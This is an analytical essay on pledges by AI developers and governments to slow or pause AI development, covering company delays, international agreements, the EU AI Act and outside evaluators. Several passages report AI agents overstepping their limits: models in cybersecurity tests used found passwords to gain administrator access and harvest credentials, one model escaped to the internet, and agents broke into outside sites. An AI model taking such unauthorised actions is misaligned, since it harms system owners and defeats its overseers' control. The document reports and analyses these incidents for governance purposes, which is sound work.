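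In mid-August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough and that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and had paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links the pause to two incidents the company had reported in late July. In one of them, its model Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. If the pause began soon after those incidents, it was already under way when Anthropic publicly denied any need to slow down, and a rival deciding whether to hold back would have wrongly concluded that Anthropic was not doing so.

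Anthropic disclosed in the prospectus for its stock market listing that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and changed settings. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5.

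### The announcement of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse, and it would wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help build more capable ones. Safety and security research is exempt from the wait.

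Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports rumours at the time that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of defeating encryption, but the company had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown. Anthropic appears to have delayed the release at its own discretion.

Anthropic may nevertheless have been close to one of its written thresholds. In April, it had defined its AI research threshold partly as progress at twice the rate expected without AI's help. METR reviewed the company's internal data, interviewed staff, and reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI. On the central estimate, progress without AI's help would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI had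 made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. At the top of the range, the figure is about 2.1, which exceeds the threshold. The comparison is rough, because METR measured well-specified tasks and AI was already helping researchers in the earlier period. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot determine whether the threshold was crossed.

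Anthropic's written policy would probably not have required the delay even with a declared threshold. Its appendix on competitors promises a delay only if the company has a clear lead or every serious rival has contained its risks, and neither was evident in November.

The delay did not stop Anthropic's sales. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but restricted Mythos to vetted organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC. The staff changes may prove a greater sacrifice than the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

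### Rivals and investors

Google did not slow its releases. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals. Google said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an index of coding agents. In China, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and the model scored within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on another index. Google and Moonshot may have planned these releases long before, so the timing doesn't prove that either company sped up because others had slowed down. But neither announced a delay to match Anthropic's.

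OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing products during their own slowdowns. On 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay calling for shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent AI should become. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

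Investors did not punish Anthropic for delaying the training of its latest AI model. The company had listed its shares on 19 November. On 30 November they opened about 7% higher and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If investors reliably rewarded restraint, developers would have much less reason to break a promise to stop.

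The rise is weak evidence of that, however. The prospectus had disclosed on 26 October that Anthropic was delaying pretraining by more than a month, so investors already knew most of the news. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes on the day of the rise. Funds that track those indexes therefore had to buy the shares. The shares were also volatile. Scripps News reports that the company's value reached $2 trillion on its first day of trading and then fell to around $1.3 trillion.

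### Critics and the companies' replies

Some critics thought the delay was too short to matter. Amodei answered in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that six weeks is "very substantial" when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair point about the race, since a six-week delay would give up half of a three-month lead. But six weeks is short compared with the work that Anthropic's old pledge might have required, which Karnofsky thought could take years.

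Others called the announcement self-serving. One widely shared post accused Anthropic of missing its schedule, presenting the delay as moral restraint and then asking for a law that would make competitors wait too. Tech Trenches, a blog by a software developer, noted that Anthropic had described the delay to investors as a risk before the listing and to the public as safety leadership afterwards. Both descriptions can be true. The early disclosure also counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company had decided on the delay before it could know how its shares would react.

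The strongest objection from the blog Tech Trenches is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. The company alone decides when its security is good enough, and Amodei did not say that anyone would check the 14-day wait or record which projects used the new model. The blog still believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law thus gives outsiders some reason to trust the delay that the essay alone does not, but no way to judge whether the work done in those six weeks was adequate.

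Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and he wants Congress to impose a longer wait on every leading developer. Anthropic has also begun working with outside evaluators based inside the company. Mowshowitz welcomed that commitment, but argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet given evaluators the employee-like access the companies had promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

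The November delay weakens Mowshowitz's February prediction that Anthropic would not hold back when that meant a large sacrifice. It does not clearly refute the prediction, because the delay lasted only six weeks and nobody outside the company knows how much Anthropic gave up. Mowshowitz now grants that Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing when it requires a near-term sacrifice.

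### Pledges and discretion

| Episode in 2026 | What prompted it | What the developer gave up | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos, February to June | Discretion, over cyber abilities | General sales of its strongest model | Public release of a model of the same class |
| OpenAI's first pause, July and August | A break-in, then the Critical threshold | Two weeks of some training, and longer for its largest run | OpenAI judged its new controls sufficient |
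| Anthropic's halt to some tests and training, from July | Incidents during tests | Several weeks of some training | Anthropic ended the training pause |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | A model's escape to the internet | 11 days of its most advanced training | OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Discretion, over the model's behaviour | A planned October release | OpenAI was still holding it back in mid-November |
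| Anthropic delays pretraining and releases, November | Discretion | At least six weeks, and general release of new frontier models | Anthropic will decide in January |

Only one of the six episodes involved a threshold written in advance, and in that case an accident had already stopped much of the work. Accidents are a poor substitute for thresholds because they prompt restraint only after something has gone wrong. They also give the developer a self-interested reason to stop. After July, OpenAI knew that its agents could compromise its own systems and expose it to lawsuits, so pausing protected the company as well as the public. Its restraint is therefore consistent with the theory and weak evidence that OpenAI would stop for a danger that fell mainly on others.

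Developers with discretion can respond to dangers that a fixed pledge does not cover. Anthropic's policy no longer mentioned cyber risks when the company withheld Mythos, and OpenAI's capability thresholds did not address GPT-6.1 Astra's tendency to exceed its instructions. Both companies could have released these models sooner if they had done only what their frameworks required.

But rivals cannot rely on restraint that nobody promised. A competitor that learns of a pause after it has ended cannot respond by pausing too, and one that learns of a delay while it is under way does not know how long it will last. A credible pledge can assure rivals of restraint in advance. None of these developers promised to hold back for longer if others joined in, so their pauses gave Google no particular reason to stop.

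The episodes were also short compared with what the strictest pledges would have required. Most lasted weeks and the longest about four months, and in each case the developer decided when to resume. They show that leading developers will accept delays of that length, at least after an accident or when they can sell other models in the meantime. None is evidence of whether a developer would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

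Amodei made a broader promise in November. He wrote that he believes AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This has the form of a conditional pledge, but the condition is a change in the company's own beliefs. Mowshowitz objected that Amodei had not explained how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. Without a test that others could apply, Anthropic could continue indefinitely without visibly breaking the promise.

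## What governments have promised on AI and what they did as the dates came near

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both asked for rules that apply to every developer, because neither company could impose rules on its rivals. Governments can impose such rules through statutes and treaties, but they have made very few promises about AI that contain both a condition and a consequence.

| Text | Who agreed to it | Condition | What follows if it is met |
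|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Nothing |
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | President Biden | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer must report its safety tests to the government |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Thresholds for severe risk, still to be written | Nothing specified |
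| EU AI Act, in force from August 2024 | EU legislators | A "high-risk" use, or training with more than 10²⁵ operations | Legal duties, backed by fines |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries | None | Nothing |
| US–China agreement, September 2026 | Both governments | An AI "incident", undefined | The two sides communicate |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | President Trump and six companies | None, since the controls always apply | No penalty for failure |
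| Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | Trump and Xi, by the American account | A "major" military operation, undefined | A human must be involved |

Only the American order and the EU law had a condition precise enough to test and a consequence with legal force. A new president revoked the order after fifteen months, and EU legislators have postponed part of the law.

### The thresholds promised at Seoul

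Britain hosted the first AI safety summit in November 2023. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the governments affirmed that developers of unusually powerful AI systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They also "encourage" these developers to be open about their plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The governments themselves promised little beyond research and further meetings, so it is hard to think of anything a signatory could do that would clearly breach the text. They may have accepted weak wording so that both the United States and China would sign.

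At the AI Seoul Summit six months later, 27 countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The UK government said they would agree on the point at which a model's capabilities could pose severe risks "without appropriate mitigations". Their examples included helping with weapons and evading human oversight. The ministers did not decide who would have to provide the mitigations, or what would happen to a model that lacked them. China attended the meetings but did not join the agreement, MLex (2024) reported, so one of the two leading AI powers had not accepted even the preparatory work.

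The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit produced no shared thresholds. About 60 countries, this time including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry.

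The American position had hardened by the India summit in February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists "the rejection of global governance" among the themes of a speech by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Later that year, ministers from all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, endorsed the non-binding, American-backed Carolina Principles, which encourage governments to regulate AI lightly, sector by sector, and to avoid creating new regulatory agencies.

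The Seoul promise set a date for a visible product, so anyone could see that governments had missed it. But the ministers had only stated a joint ambition, so no single government had to explain the failure. METR could name the four companies that had not published a safety framework on time, whereas 27 countries and the EU shared the blame for the missing thresholds. Governments had become more interested in growth and in their own AI industries. This change had little to do with the danger, which by 2026 had grown enough for OpenAI to place a model at its highest level for cybersecurity. Companies meanwhile wrote their own thresholds, each defined differently.

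### An American threshold that lasted fifteen months

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden ordered developers to report their safety tests to the government if they used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Nobody knows exactly how dangerous a model of that size is, but developers can count the operations before training begins and cannot easily claim that the count is ambiguous. The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The first model to pass the threshold was probably xAI's Grok 3, which came out the following month.

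Trump's party had promised during the 2024 campaign to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and he would have done so whatever models were about to appear. In Kydland and Prescott's theory, a government breaks its earlier plan even though its aims have not changed, whereas here the aims changed with the president. The result is much the same for anyone relying on a promise, and elections make this a regular danger. An executive order offers little protection because the next president can cancel it with a signature.

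### Europe's high-risk deadline

The EU put its conditions into a statute, which is much harder to undo. Under the AI Act, companies whose systems serve "high-risk" purposes such as hiring, credit scoring, marking exams or controlling borders must manage risks, keep records, use suitable data and allow for human oversight. These extra duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and similar ones for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later.

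In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A spokesman for the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, said there would be no "stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. In November the Commission proposed a delay. The European Parliament and the member states agreed, and their amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the delayed duties would have applied. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

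The Commission's main reason for the delay was that companies could not yet know how to comply. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would turn broad duties into specific steps, and several member states had not appointed authorities to enforce those duties. The Commission had also missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. It presented the delay as part of a wider effort to simplify rules that it believed were holding back European companies.

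Civil society groups called the plan a rollback of people's rights. The EU's data protection authorities worried about postponing central protections while AI was spreading quickly, and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. The delay also gives companies another sixteen months to sell systems that may never have to meet the full requirements, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are largely exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

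The answers to the four questions from the theory section mostly point to time inconsistency. The new information concerned how ready companies and regulators were, and gave no reason to think that a biased hiring system was less harmful than legislators had believed in 2024. Much of that information was foreseeable, since the standards were already late when the Commission ruled out a pause. The amendment took effect in the last week before the deadline, although it had been proposed about eight months earlier and legislators debated it in public. The strongest point in the amendment's favour is the procedure, because two elected or accountable bodies had to approve the change and either could have refused.

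The delay was defensible, because if the duties had applied on time, companies would have spent money guessing what the missing standards would require, and some would have guessed wrong. But the institutions that asked for more time were partly responsible for the lack of preparation, and companies that complied early gained nothing over those that waited. A company planning for December 2027 now has reason to wonder whether that date will move too.

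Parliament and the member states did remove one serious weakness from the Commission's proposal by choosing fixed dates. The Commission had wanted the duties to start a set time after it confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, with the later dates as a final limit. It would therefore have decided when its own condition was met, as AI developers do under their frameworks.

The amendment also left in place the part of the Act closest to a safety framework. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its developer must notify the Commission, assess the dangers and reduce them. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to fine developers, and it can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. It decides case by case whether to use these powers, and crossing the threshold does not stop development.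 These rules are still much firmer than anything governments have promised one another.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, his preferred name for AI, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and Elon Musk for xAI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the signatories described the accord as "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements.

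The accord commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits". The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reproduces much of its text.

1. Internal controls monitor the abilities and alignment of its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
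2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses them too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The second, third and fourth layers address a weakness of safety frameworks, which is that companies judge themselves. But each company chooses its own auditor, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the signatories did not agree on a common testing method. The Accord also sets no capability threshold and no point at which a company must stop. Five of the six companies had promised at Seoul in 2024 not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Under the Accord, a company that finds a serious problem must fix it but can keep training in the meantime.

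This may have been deliberate. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories allowed that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," but gave no date or condition.

The Accord got its first deadlines on 3 December, when officials met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the companies have until the end of 2026 to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for setting up the controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and "will aim to" have the board committee meet. These dates make breaches easier to detect, since outsiders will be able to see whether a company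 has hired an auditor. The companies have not settled whether the auditor's findings will become public.

In the same statement the White House repeated its view that recent discoveries by AI companies about cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be right, but the government had never written down what would count as such a threat, so nobody could judge the discoveries against a standard set in advance.

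### Washington and Beijing

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The official accounts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely, though the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the next exchange would take place "by November", while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue" and said "in November". American officials claimed that the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term, but China's statement did not use it.

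Neither government defined "incident." The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who would sit at each end of the line. Two days before the leaders met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had still not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. These gaps let a government embarrassed by what its companies' agents have done decide that the event was not an incident.

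The channel could still be useful. In the same Straits Times report, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents breaking into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure by themselves. He notes that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack. A government in that position would want to be believed, so it has a reason to use the channel even without a penalty for staying silent. That makes a communication channel much easier to sustain than a promise to hold back.

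Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that they would advance the dialogue, share methods for testing advanced models and set up the direct channel (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). Afterwards, the two sides described the results differently.

Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi would do "joint guardrails", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), but he gave no details of their content or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bessent was more specific in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, describing an agreement that neither side would launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*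 (2026), which follows China's official news agency, reports a more general remark by Xi that the countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

Bessent's version contains a real obligation, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the obligation would work or how anyone would monitor it. Both would have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. An outsider can see that a strike took place but would struggle to learn whether a person or a program approved it.

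Trump's other statements make the guardrails harder to interpret. When Xi pressed for safeguards in Washington in September, Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports that in a speech at the same Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he conceded that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management, but said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation and anything that could control or restrain the technology. He may have meant that he would accept rules agreed between two governments but not rules from an international body, or he may have been speaking loosely on one or both occasions. These statements give a Chinese official little basis for predicting what the United States will do if a dangerous model appears.

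Xi also has to consider how long Trump can deliver. Trump told him there would be no problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thought this had reduced Trump's room to deliver on his promises. An understanding between two leaders, without a published text, is probably no more durable than the executive order that Trump revoked.

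### Three explanations for the lack of restraint

A pessimist can explain this record with Fearon's argument about shifting power, since advanced AI might give one state a decisive advantage. In the worked example, a developer lost a further 30 if it stopped while its rival went on. Suppose a government in the same position would lose 300, because the rival's lead would be permanent. At 90% confidence that the rival will stop, the penalty needed to keep the promise rises from 5.8 to about 33. The government would need to be almost 99% confident to bring the penalty back to 5.8.

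American conduct in November partly fits this view. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries. Yet the United States still agreed to talk, even though it believed it was ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve discussions. Chan also thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Nobody has yet seen how either government behaves when it believes a decisive advantage is months away.

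Chatham House, the British foreign-policy institute, took a more hopeful view in March 2026, arguing that a crisis makes agreement possible. The best-known precedent is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line between their capitals the following June and on a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963. The events of 2026 show some of the same pattern. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it later emerged that the company's agents had hacked other sites, including an Australian government data portal. Washington and Beijing set up their channel in September. Trump announced guardrails in November while he was under pressure over technology outages at home, which had led him to replace his cyber director.

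The accidents of 2026 have so far produced an equivalent of the direct line but nothing like the test ban. That may be because they were much smaller than the missile crisis. They also happened at American companies, so China had less reason to see them as a shared failure. Relying on a crisis is risky, because an accident large enough to frighten both governments into a treaty might be one that the treaty should have prevented, and the two governments might blame each other for it.

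American officials offer a third explanation, that restraint would hand the lead to an adversary. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that American laboratories had to keep their advantage as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. This is a strong argument against stopping alone, as the worked example showed, but a much weaker one against a joint pause that each side can verify, because the leader would keep its lead.

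China is behind, so a pause on equal terms would preserve the American lead, which the chip restrictions make harder to close. Xi's calls for safeguards may reflect sincere concern about AI, an interest in slowing the leader, or both. American sceptics cannot tell from his speeches which it is. They would learn more from whether China accepted limits on its own laboratories, including limits that still applied after those laboratories had caught up.

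In July 2026, the signatories of an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the joint capacity to slow AI development if necessary, a more modest request than a pause. Governments could build this capacity without first agreeing on thresholds, which they had given up trying to do after Seoul. It would also make a later promise to pause less risky for each side, because the means of coordinating the pause would already exist. Opponents can reply that a government that builds the capacity will come under pressure to use it. Building it also would not settle when to slow down or who would decide, so governments would be just as tempted to continue when the time came.

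Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. As a small step, either government could publish a definition of an incident or name an office at its end of the channel without giving up any of its lead.

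## Institutional features that make a conditional pledge hold

In the worked example, a developer keeps its promise to stop if the penalty for breaking it is at least 40 − 38q, where q is the probability that its rival stops too. That calculation treated the penalty as certain. In practice a developer that goes on may escape it, because nobody finds out or nobody is willing to act. If P is the size of the penalty and d is the chance that the developer actually incurs it, the promise holds when

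d × P ≥ 40 − 38q

Institutions can raise P, d or q. They can also reduce what a developer loses by stopping, which is where the 40 and the 38 come from. The inequality applies only while the pledge is in force, so the rules for amending or leaving the pledge matter as much as the penalty.

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, made published safety frameworks legally enforceable. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework, comply with it, and review it at least once a year (Mayer Brown, 2025). A company that ignores its framework now breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

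The law also discourages non-declaration. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, large developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about their compliance with their frameworks. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that certain employees may report violations to the attorney general or federal regulators without retaliation. Employees see test results that outsiders don't, so protecting them raises d. But a company can truthfully call its results ambiguous when they are, as Anthropic's biology test results were.

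The $1 million fine itself adds little to P. According to the Associated Press report on WPXI, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares, about 80,000 times the fine. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $3 million for repeated violations, still tiny by comparison. A company would probably care more about the lawsuits and lost customers that might follow a violation.

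European fines can be much larger. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out what the Act requires for the most capable models. Signatories commit to defining levels of risk in advance, going ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, and sending the EU's AI Office their frameworks and any updates. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

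Such laws are often criticized for punishing breach while leaving revision easy, and this is largely true of California's. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody has to approve it. A company could therefore loosen a threshold on the day its model reached it, keep working, and justify the change up to 30 days later. The required justification gives some protection, because a dishonest one might count as a misleading statement, but it is a much smaller obstacle than a fine or a pause.

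Developers have an easier way out of a pledge than revising it, because each one chooses which document the law will enforce. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and OpenAI also has a separate legal framework. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that Anthropic will write one document for the law and another "for real" if necessary. A kinder reading is that companies promise more in a voluntary policy when a court cannot hold them to every sentence of it. Either way, the promises that are hardest to keep may not be legally enforceable.

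The complaint is weaker against the EU AI Act. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk comes from the Act itself, so a company cannot remove it by rewriting its own framework, which it can do without anyone else's consent. Only legislators can remove the duty. They have already postponed other parts of the Act, but a postponement needs the consent of Parliament and the member states.

Ordinary liability law makes a developer pay for more of the harm it causes to outsiders, so the developer gains more from a pause that avoids that harm. Amodei wants new legislation to leave this liability intact, so that companies can still be sued even if they comply with the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that liability is enough by itself. Liability applies only after the damage is done, and no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets.

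### Outsiders who can say that a threshold has been met

A fine for passing a threshold has no effect if nobody declares that the threshold has been passed. Suppose the penalty for knowingly passing it is 50. If the developer is 90% sure that its rival will stop, a 12% chance of exposure is enough to make it stop too. The chance must be 42% if it thinks the rival is equally likely to stop or go on, and 80% if it is certain that the rival will go on. Evaluators who work inside the company could raise the chance of exposure much more than readers of its published reports could.

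Bank supervision is a model for checking whether companies keep their pledges. Supervisors keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks all year, with access to internal records and the legal power to order changes. Amodei proposed something similar for AI in September 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as wanting evaluators to check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this.

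Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators and the company know about its systems, and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to these without revealing the redacted material.

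Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic's lowest tier covers narrow investigations, and evaluators need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the biological and chemical part of Anthropic's risk report, is in this tier. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. To judge a risk, evaluators often need the information that companies most want to protect.

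OpenAI's version, which began on 16 November, is more limited. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements with METR and three other organisations, each with its own subject. Apollo Research, for example, has six people at OpenAI for four months to study whether models might covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

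The small size of evaluation teams is another problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established procedure, whereas six people at an AI company will spend most of their time keeping up with its paperwork. Companies also choose their evaluators and can decline to renew them, so an evaluator that depends on being invited back has some reason to be lenient, even if it owns no shares in the company.

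The larger gap is in authority. METR can publish a finding that a model is dangerous, which would make a penalty from customers, regulators or employees more likely. But it cannot oblige Anthropic to act by declaring that a threshold in the company's policy has been crossed. Neither company's arrangement includes anything like a bank examiner's power to order changes.

### The agency and the waiting period

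Amodei's proposals for legislation would supply some of that authority. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the main provisions. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the model. The government could block public releases and internal training if the risk to the public were unacceptable, under a defined procedure meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls."

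Amodei also wants a company that has built a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and an agency could make the wait much longer. The aim is to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding. This has advantages as a conditional pledge. The condition is easier to recognise than "helps a novice make a weapon", the action has a definite length, and the wait would apply to every leading American developer at once, which raises q. It also costs less than a full pause, because the company can sell the new model in the meantime.

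Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated how long the wait would delay AI progress. If it began in January 2027 and covered every improvement in models, it would delay the point at which AI could fully automate AI research by a median of about two months, and the point at which it could do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout. Under the same model, the six-week delay to pretraining slows progress by only two or three days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. These figures depend on assumptions about how AI speeds up research, and he stresses that they are very uncertain. They suggest that a rule about how a company uses its models can slow AI progress more than a longer delay to one training run.

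The mathematician Olle Häggström calls the 14-day offer inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car. If six more generations of models separated the present from dangerous AI, as he supposes for the sake of argument, six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks at most.

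The rule's weak point is the phrase "significantly greater capabilities". A developer could release a series of small improvements, none of them individually significant, and never have to wait. Lifland assumes that the rule would cover every improvement, and calls that assumption generous. Somebody would also have to decide which models count. If the developer decided, the problem of non-declaration would recur, because it could avoid the wait by not declaring that a model qualifies.

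### Consequences that nobody has to vote for

Even when everyone can see a breach, the people who should punish it may prefer not to. France and Germany escaped sanctions over their budget deficits because other finance ministers would not vote to impose them. One remedy is to reverse the voting rule, so that the penalty applies unless members vote to block it.

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme, and UN Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted earlier UN sanctions in return. Under an arrangement that became known as the snapback, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto.

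Requiring a vote to continue sanctions relief, rather than to impose sanctions, makes sanctions much more likely. Suppose that each of the UN Security Council's five permanent members would favour sanctions with a probability of 70%, independently of the others. An ordinary resolution imposes sanctions only if all five accept it, which happens 17% of the time. Under the snapback, sanctions return unless all five accept continued relief, so they return about 99.8% of the time.

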